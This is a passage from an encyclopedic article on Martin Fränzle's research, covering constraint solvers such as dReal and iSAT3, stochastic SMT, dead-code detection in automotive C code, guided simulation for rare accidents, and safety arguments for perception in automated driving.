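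The solver dReal, which Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke presented in 2013, also uses interval propagation but gives the uncertain answer a precise meaning. For a tolerance δ chosen by the user, dReal returns either "unsatisfiable", which means that the formula has no solution, or "δ-satisfiable", which means that it has a solution if each constraint may be violated by up to δ. With δ = 0.001, dReal may return "δ-satisfiable" for the equation above, since x = 1 misses by only 0.000001. With a δ below 0.000001, it must return "unsatisfiable". If the variables have bounded ranges, the underlying procedure always finishes in principle.

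dReal's guarantee is cleaner than iSAT's candidate box, and it is close in spirit to Fränzle's own argument that safety should not depend on infinite precision. A system that is only δ-unsafe is one that a small disturbance might make unsafe, which an engineer would want to know anyway. Neither tool escapes the exponential growth in the worst case.

### Differential equations

The thermostat formula above uses the known solution of its differential equation, but most nonlinear differential equations have no closed-form solution. In 2008 Andreas Eggers, Fränzle and Herde extended iSAT to handle differential equations directly, an approach they called SAT modulo ODE (ordinary differential equation). The solver computes an enclosure, a region guaranteed to contain every solution from a given box of starting values.

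For instance, if the heater is on and the room starts anywhere from 19 to 21 degrees, the temperature after 22 minutes is between 20.11 and 22.05. If the formula requires more than 23 degrees at that time, the solver has found a conflict and can learn from it as before. If it requires more than 22, the solver can follow the equation backwards in time and narrow the starting range to temperatures above 20.95.

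Enclosures tend to become too large. For example, if the equations rotate a square of possible states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box that contains it has sides about 1.41 times as long. If the solver rotates that box in turn and encloses the result in a new one every 45 degrees, the sides are 16 times as long as the original square's after one full rotation, although the real states are back where they began.

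In 2015 Eggers and Fränzle, with Nacim Ramdani and Nedialko Nedialkov, combined two better methods. One was VNODE-LP, Nedialkov's solver for guaranteed enclosures, which reduces this growth. The other encloses all solutions between two simpler ones when the equations allow it. In the thermostat example, a room that starts warmer stays warmer, so the curves starting at 19 and 21 degrees enclose every curve that starts between them. The combination gave tight enclosures for problems that VNODE-LP could not handle alone. The test cases included a conveyor belt whose loads alternately stick and slip. Eggers's thesis on the subject won an award from the Engineering Chamber of Lower Saxony in 2015.

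### Probabilities

When a component may fail with a known probability, an unsafe run almost always exists, so it is more useful to ask how likely one is. Fränzle, Holger Hermanns of Saarland University and Teige introduced stochastic SMT in 2008 to address this problem. A variable in a stochastic SMT formula can be either a choice or a random draw, and the order of the variables matters.

Suppose someone first chooses x to be 0 or 1, and then y is drawn at random, with probability 0.6 for 0 and 0.4 for 1. The constraint is y = x. Choosing 0 succeeds with probability 0.6 and choosing 1 with probability 0.4, so the value of the formula is 0.6. If y were drawn first, one could set x to match it, and the value would be 1. In general, the solver takes the maximum over choices and the weighted average over random draws.

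In a model of a system, the choices can represent anything the designer can't predict, and the result is the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps. Allowing more steps can't lower this probability. A result above the permitted risk therefore proves that the design is too dangerous, but a result below it shows only that the risk is acceptable for the first k steps.

The calculation also takes a lot of computation, since two choices and two random outcomes per step give more than a million combinations after ten steps. The solver can skip some of them. Once it has calculated a probability of 0.6 for x = 0, it can abandon x = 1 as soon as the outcome y = 0 fails, because x = 1 can then reach at most 0.4. Teige's thesis developed the technique. According to the University of Oldenburg, Yang Gao, another of Fränzle's doctoral students, extended it in a 2017 thesis to random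 variables with continuous ranges.

### Dead code in embedded C programs

In industry, the solvers were applied to ordinary software. From 2014 to 2016 Fränzle coordinated AVACS's only transfer project with industry. The universities of Oldenburg and Freiburg worked with SICK, a sensor manufacturer in Waldkirch, and BTC Embedded Systems (BTC-ES), an Oldenburg company that sells testing and verification tools. By then Teige worked for BTC-ES.

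The project dealt with dead code, which is program lines that can never run. Engineers often design a controller as a diagram and let a tool translate it into C. The University of Freiburg's *Accurate Dead Code Detection in Embedded C Code by Arithmetic Constraint Solving* explains that such tools generate branches for every context in which a block might appear, and some are useless in the context where it does appear. Programmers also add dead code themselves, for example by checking for errors that can't occur or by reusing old code. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, discourages unreachable code and recommends measuring how much of a program the tests execute. If the tests never reach a line, someone has to find out whether a test is missing or the line is dead, which can take hours or days.

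If bounded model checking treats "the program executes this line" as the unsafe state, a satisfying answer provides inputs for the missing test. To prove a line dead, the solver must show that the program can't reach it in any number of steps. Neubauer, Scheibler and colleagues used k-induction and Craig interpolation for this in *Accurate Dead Code Detection in Embedded C Code by Arithmetic Constraint Solving*, an extended abstract on the project. Craig interpolation takes a proof about k steps and extracts a simpler statement that may hold for any number of steps.

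iSAT3 reasoned about real numbers, whereas C programs use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 1 equals 10²⁰, so a program can execute a branch with this condition. A solver for real numbers would wrongly call the branch dead. The Freiburg and Oldenburg researchers therefore wrote new propagation rules.

The difficult part was reasoning backwards from a result to its inputs. If x and the sum x + y are both 10²⁰, ordinary subtraction gives y = 0 and would exclude the valid solution y = 1. Every y between roughly −8,192 and 8,192 gives the same sum after rounding, so the rule has to keep all of them. The solver also needed a separate marker for "not a number", the result of operations such as the square root of −1, because such a value is neither less than zero nor greater than or equal to zero and so doesn't fit into any interval.

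Neubauer and colleagues report that iSAT3 proved more lines of code to be dead than CBMC, an established checker that translates arithmetic into operations on individual bits. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the solver, because iSAT3 used interpolation and CBMC used k-induction. Their method also couldn't yet handle hand-written code that depends heavily on interrupts, which the project was required to cover.

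### Commercial use and the state of the tool

BTC-ES licensed the technology, and the University of Oldenburg reported in 2018 that the company was selling it. iSAT3 became one of several engines in the product BTC EmbeddedPlatform. Scheibler and colleagues report a case study that tested the product on 179 requirements for two large Ford models. The product settled 80 per cent of them, while academic model checkers proved at most 20 per cent. This result is only partly due to iSAT3, because the product also contains CBMC and other engines.

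Mentel, Seufert and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Dead-Code Detection with IC3 using SMT-LIBv2 Solvers* (2025), using 8,778 problems from customers' automotive code, each limited to one hour and four gigabytes of memory. The product's version of iSAT3 includes IC3, a method that searches for a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. iSAT3 found 7,622 lines reachable, proved 1,003 dead and left 153 undecided. The general-purpose solvers Z3 and cvc5, running a separate implementation of IC3, proved at most 864 dead. An older version of Bitwuzla, another general-purpose solver, proved more lines dead than iSAT3 (1,015) but also left more undecided (177).

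A difference of twelve is meaningful because the researchers suspect that only about 1,100 of the lines are dead and that around 100 are really hard for IC3. Freely available solvers have thus caught up with iSAT3 on the task for which its developers adapted it. This is partly due to an idea from iSAT3, which is to treat x = a as two bounds, x ≥ a and x ≤ a, that the solver can drop separately. In one configuration, this allowed Bitwuzla to solve 1,643 more problems.

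The tool is therefore still in commercial use, and BTC-ES and Freiburg researchers were still working on it in 2025. Among the academic versions, HySAT will receive no further maintenance apart from bug fixes, according to its University of Oldenburg page. The University of Freiburg offers iSAT3 up to version 0.04 for research and evaluation, but commercial users need written permission.

Fränzle's group has also used iSAT on neural networks. A 2021 paper by Dominik Grundt, Sorin Liviu Jurj, Willem Hagemann, Paul Kröger and Fränzle covers networks whose neurons use the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input z is at most 2, its output is at most 0.881, so requiring an output above 0.9 causes a conflict.

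Grundt and colleagues compared a dedicated propagation rule for the sigmoid with building the function from operations that iSAT already had and with approximating it. Both exact encodings clearly outperformed the approximation, and the dedicated rule was always at least as fast as the composed one. The networks were small, and the proofs concern only the relation between a network's inputs and outputs, so showing that a vehicle using one is safe requires further arguments. In 2023 Farzaneh Moradkhani, Connor Fibich and Fränzle applied iSAT to LSTM networks, which carry information from one input to the next. Verifying them over several inputs again means writing out one copy of the network for each step.

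## Safety evidence for automated driving at Oldenburg and OFFIS

A safety proof needs a precise model of the system, but nobody has one for road traffic. Drivers look away, and a camera system can mistake a pedestrian for a waste bin. Fränzle therefore combined formal methods with statistics in his research on driving.

Fränzle often wrote with Werner Damm, who had led AVACS. In 2026 Fränzle, Jürgen Niehaus and Bernd Westphal published *Engineering Safe and Trustworthy Cyber Physical Systems*, a volume of essays for Damm's 71st birthday. Rauh, Finkbeiner and Kröger's *Design and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) is a similar volume for Fränzle's 60th birthday.

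### Projects with industry

The main projects moved from helping human drivers to approving self-driving cars. The dates come from the 2018 CV on the University of Oldenburg website.

| Project | Dates | Subject | Partners or funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMoST and IMoST II | January 2007 – March 2013 | Driver assistance | University of Oldenburg, OFFIS, DLR in Brunswick |
| SaLsA | November 2009 – October 2012 | Autonomous transport vehicles in outdoor yards | Götting, Fraunhofer IML, Innotec DATA, ifm electronic |
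| DENSO contracts | May – December 2013, June 2014 – January 2015 | Safety of autonomous driving | DENSO Automotive |
| Volkswagen contract | September 2013 – May 2014 | Extra information services for driver assistance | Volkswagen's corporate research |
| PEGASUS | January 2016 – December 2018 | Criteria, tools and test scenarios for approving highly automated driving | Federal economics ministry |
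| ENABLE-S3 | May 2016 – April 2019 | Validation of highly automated systems | European Union and federal research ministry |

Fränzle was an applicant for IMoST (Integrated Modelling for Safe Transportation), coordinated one of its subprojects and sat on the project's board for all six years. The CV lists no role for him in SaLsA, PEGASUS or ENABLE-S3. He also worked on lorries that travel in platoons, with Volkswagen, the Swedish university KTH and a Spanish haulage company, among others. OFFIS lists a project after PEGASUS, from 2019 to 2023, on validating cars at automation levels 4 and 5. These cars need no human ready to take over, although at level 4 this is true only under specified conditions.

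### Guided simulation

Automated cars must be safer than human drivers before they can operate in the European Union, a requirement known as a positive risk balance. *Verifying Safety of Safety Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization*, which describes this requirement, assumes that severe accidents have a probability of about one in a million or less.

Random simulation is a poor way to measure such a probability. If one simulated journey in a million ends in an accident, ten thousand journeys will almost certainly contain none. Establishing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below one in a million requires about three million journeys without an accident. A single computer that simulates one journey per minute would need nearly six years to run them.

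Guided simulation makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for this by weighting each run. Suppose an accident happens exactly when the driver looks away and the car ahead brakes hard at the same moment. Each event has a probability of one in a thousand, and they are independent, so the true risk is one in a million. The guided simulation raises both probabilities to one half, so a quarter of the runs end in an accident. Each event is really only 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 times as likely as in the simulation, so each of these runs counts as 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004 of an accident. A quarter of 0.000004 is one in a million, which matches the true risk, and ten thousand runs are enough to estimate it to within a few per cent.

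In a real simulation, nobody knows in advance which events to make more frequent. Puch, Fränzle and Gerwinn (2018) used reinforcement learning to identify them in *Quantitative Risk Assessment of Safety-Critical Systems via Guided Simulation for Rare Events*. The random choices in each run form a path through a tree, which grows as new possibilities arise in the simulation. The algorithm learns from earlier runs which branches to follow more often. They applied the method to driver assistance just before a possible crash, with a computer model in place of the human driver. Stefan Puch was Fränzle's doctoral student, and Sebastian Gerwinn had been a postdoctoral researcher in Fränzle's group before moving to Bosch.

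Puch and colleagues compared their technique with cross-entropy methods, an established way to choose the altered probabilities, and also evaluated it on a simple probabilistic benchmark. The main difference is that their search tries to lower the upper end of the interval estimated for the risk, even if the interval as a whole becomes wider. For example, an interval of 0.1 to 2 in a million is wider than one of 1 to 2.5 in a million, but only the first shows that the risk is no higher than 2 in a million.

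This is a sensible choice for safety evidence, but guided runs can miss a cause of accidents, and the interval may not reveal the error. Suppose the example has a second cause, also with a probability of one in a million, and the algorithm never learns to guide runs toward it. Ten thousand guided runs will probably miss it, and the estimate will then be half the true risk.

The method also assumes that the simulation model is correct. If the virtual driver reacts faster than real drivers, even a precise estimate will be wrong. Fränzle returned to this problem in 2023 with Birte Neurohr, Tjark Koopmann and Eike Möhlmann, in a paper on how to determine whether a simulation model is valid for verifying automated driving.

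### What to verify in a learnt component

A self-driving car also has to recognise its surroundings. Engineers train a neural network for this because nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like, so a verifier has no specification to check the network against. Damm, Fränzle, Gerwinn and Paul Kröger addressed this problem for highly automated vehicles in *Perspectives on the Validation and Verification of Machine Learning Systems* (2018). In *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, a talk for the German transport safety network SafeTRANS, Fränzle proposed combining statistical guarantees for the learnt part with knowledge of the car's architecture and the physical world.

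The statistical part concerns how well a network's performance on examples predicts its performance on new cases. For instance, if a detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen test images, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on new images from the same source is below one in a thousand. But one error in a thousand images is far too many for a car that processes several images a second.

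Physics and architecture can close part of the gap. A pedestrian can't vanish between two images, so a car can be built to keep braking until the road has looked clear in five images in a row. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image out of ten, and the errors are independent, the probability that it misses the same pedestrian five times in a row is one in 100,000. Fränzle described traditional safety mechanisms as a bridge between the performance of the perception system and the safety of the whole driving function. Verification then covers the whole function, with the network's error rate as one input.

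### Decisions that are safer than perception

*Safer Than Perception* (2023) applied this idea to the conditions that a car checks before a risky manoeuvre. It presented a method for proving that a car misjudges such a condition much less often than it misclassifies individual objects. Fränzle wrote it with Willem Hagemann and Astrid Rakow, both by then at the DLR institute in Oldenburg, and with Damm and Mani Swaminathan. In 2024, Fränzle and Hein published a second paper with the same main title, which showed how to rewrite a condition to make it more reliable.

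Fränzle and Hein note that human drivers travel, on average, considerably more than a million kilometres between injury accidents. By contrast, they cite object detection rates that often drop below two thirds in poor visibility, and classification accuracy that easily falls below 90 per cent. These figures date from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the best current systems, but the argument applies whenever perception errors are too frequent for the manoeuvre to be safe.

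Their model divides the area around the car into a grid and records what the car perceives in each cell. To pass an obstacle, the car must establish that something blocks its own lane and that the oncoming lane is clear. In their example, the check of the oncoming lane covers pedestrians up to 20 cells ahead, cars up to 40 and motorcycles up to 60. Many perception errors do not change the result of either check. The car should stay in its lane whether it recognises four oncoming pedestrians or only three, and a tyre on the road is an obstacle even if the car takes it for debris.

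Other errors change the answer, and their effect depends on how the condition is worded. Suppose the car monitors 15 cells for a flat obstacle, and every relevant obstacle covers exactly six of them. Without perception errors, "at least one cell is occupied" and "at least six cells are occupied" are then equivalent. Fränzle and Hein calculated what happens if the detector reports an obstacle in 20 per cent of empty cells and 85 per cent of occupied ones, with independent errors.

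| Occupied cells required | False alarms when the road is clear | Detection of a single obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | over 99.99% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Requiring reports from six of the 15 cells instead of one reduces false alarms about sixteenfold. Much of this gain comes from how poor the old rule was, since a false report in any cell triggered it. Compared with the 20 per cent error rate of a single cell, the improvement is only about threefold, and the new rule misses one real obstacle in six.

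The best threshold depends on which error is more dangerous. Fränzle and Hein treat a false alarm as the dangerous error here because it can cause an unnecessary manoeuvre. Missing a car in the oncoming lane is much worse than a false alarm, so a low threshold is safer there. They acknowledge that a condition combining both kinds of check may require compromises.

They also showed how to find the best wording automatically. Suppose an obstacle always covers both of two cells. If the car perceives only one of them as occupied, it must have made an error, and the designer can choose whether the condition should then count as true or false. With the error rates above, counting it as false whichever cell is perceived as occupied gives 4 per cent false alarms and detects 72 per cent of obstacles. Counting it as true gives 36 per cent false alarms and detects 98 per cent of obstacles. An optimisation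 program can make the choices that detect the most obstacles without exceeding a permitted rate of false alarms. If no choice stays within the limit, no equivalent wording of the condition can meet the safety target.

The number of cases doubles with every cell, and the direct method becomes impractical at considerably more than 20 cells. Fränzle and Hein proposed grouping cases that have the same probability, but they had no experimental results yet. A student project was implementing the method.

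The assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the calculation. Fränzle and Hein write that the results improve exponentially on a finer grid. If every cell is split into four, an obstacle covers 24 of 60 cells, and requiring 24 reports cuts false alarms from 6.1 per cent to 0.03 per cent. But the four small cells come from the same part of the same image, and if they are always right or wrong together, the rate stays at 6.1 per cent. If low sun also makes the whole road look blocked in one scene out of a hundred, no threshold can bring false alarms below 1 per cent.

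Fränzle and Hein expect errors in neighbouring cells to be related and left this to future work. They argue that the effects should be similar in kind because real objects are also connected, which gives the car additional information. This is plausible, but a safety case requires a numerical estimate. The optimisation does not require independence and can use the probabilities of joint errors, but someone would have to measure them, which is hardest for rare joint failures.

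Another objection is that the error rates apply only to the conditions in which engineers measured them, and a car may meet traffic unlike its test data. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) discusses this problem. Fränzle belonged to its nine-member academic core team, as did Damm, Christel Baier and Holger Hermanns. The roadmap presents the joint position of this team and an industrial team from companies such as Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen.

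The roadmap proposes specifying the conditions in which a system may operate and making the system detect when it leaves them. For example, a motorway function might be permitted only where there are no roadworks, and would have to detect roadworks early enough for the driver to take over. This detection also depends on perception. According to the roadmap, neural networks tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, and rigorous guarantees that they will flag such inputs are largely missing.

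### Drivers, operators and automation

Whether a driver assistance system prevents an accident also depends on the driver. A warning two seconds before a collision helps someone who needs one second to brake, but it may be too late for someone who first has to look up from a phone. IMoST therefore worked with driver models, programs that imitate human attention and behaviour. Fränzle co-supervised Bertram Wortelen's 2014 thesis on simulating where a driver directs attention, and Lars Weber's 2017 thesis on how different rear-view mirrors affect the gaps drivers accept when changing lanes. Claus Möbus was the first supervisor of both.

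Later work tried to take measurements directly from the person in the car. In 2019 Damm, Fränzle, Andreas Lüdtke, Jochem Rieger, Alexander Trende and Anirudh Unni published a paper on combining driver models with neurophysiological sensors to control automated vehicles in mixed traffic. A 2020 paper by Trende, Franziska Hartwich, Cornelia Schmidt and Fränzle combined data on the traffic situation with physiological and individual data to detect when a passenger feels uncertain during automated overtaking.

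These studies concern particular situations, but in *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), Damm, Hess and colleagues tried to provide a general framework for people and machines that work together. The first of its three parts has 22 authors, including Fränzle, Hagemann, Rakow and Lüdtke, as well as sociologists, psychologists and engineers from Oldenburg, Munich and Vanderbilt University in Tennessee.

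The architecture is a common set of concepts for describing such systems. A model can include what each participant believes about the world, how confident it is, and what it knows about its partner's abilities and intentions. This matters because partners can perceive the same situation differently. Damm and colleagues point to several aircraft crashes in which the pilot was mistaken about the autopilot's state. A model that includes only the autopilot's actual state can't represent this error.

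The second part, led by Klaus Bengler, turns the concepts into requirements for how people and machines interact. The third, with Damm and Fränzle as its first two authors, defines the concepts precisely using game theory, which can describe several participants who act on incomplete information. Cooperative driving is one of the examples in the first part, but the case study in the other two concerns an aircraft cockpit, and its hazard analysis is preliminary. The architecture can be used to state questions about shared control precisely, but it does not yet provide evidence that a particular car is safe.

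*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), by Mehrnoush Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, concerns how much control the machine should have at a given moment in a human cyber-physical system (HCPS). A distracted driver may need more help, but a sudden change of control can itself cause confusion. Model learning infers a state machine from observed behaviour, so nobody has to write the model by hand.

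Ishan Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle dealt with spatial rules in *Abstract Scene Graphs*. A scene graph represents objects as points and their relations, such as "in front of" or "in the same lane", as links between them. A rule like "no pedestrian is between the car and the stop line" becomes a pattern in the graph, which a monitor can check for violations while the car drives. Such a graph is closer to how people state traffic rules than a list of grid cells is. But if the monitor gets its graph from the car's own perception system, the graph will omit any pedestrian the system has missed.

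### AI components as a challenge for formal methods

Fränzle brought these subjects together in *AI Components for High Integrity, Safety-Critical Human-Cyber-Physical Systems*, a tutorial for an international school in Chongqing in April 2024. It appeared in *Engineering Trustworthy Software Systems* (Bowen, Gomes and Liu, 2025). He called such components "a challenge for formal methods" in the subtitle.

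Fränzle and Hein argue that improving computer vision in isolation may not be the most effective way to make a car safe. They also argue that a safety analysis will fail if it treats the car as only as reliable as its weakest part, because no available perception system is reliable enough. They propose instead to work out which errors lead to a dangerous decision and design the rest of the car to tolerate them.

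The SafeTRANS roadmap applies the same reasoning to adversarial robustness, the requirement that a network's output not change when someone alters its input slightly. It criticises common definitions for treating all misclassifications alike, although mistaking a pedestrian for a waste bin is much more serious than mistaking a car for a lorry. Demanding robustness against every small change can also make a network less accurate. The roadmap suggests concentrating on inputs that are likely to occur and could affect safety.

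They also want learning methods to use physical laws. A driver who loses control in a bend knows, without trying it, that a higher speed would have been worse. According to the roadmap, researchers do not yet understand well how to make algorithms generalise this way.

The contributors wrote most of the roadmap in 2021, when they saw a "broad retreat from highly autonomous driving" in the car industry. Driverless taxis have since begun carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Their accident records provide evidence that was not available then, but only for particular streets and software versions. An operator who moves to a new city or changes the perception software still needs to show why the old figures should hold.
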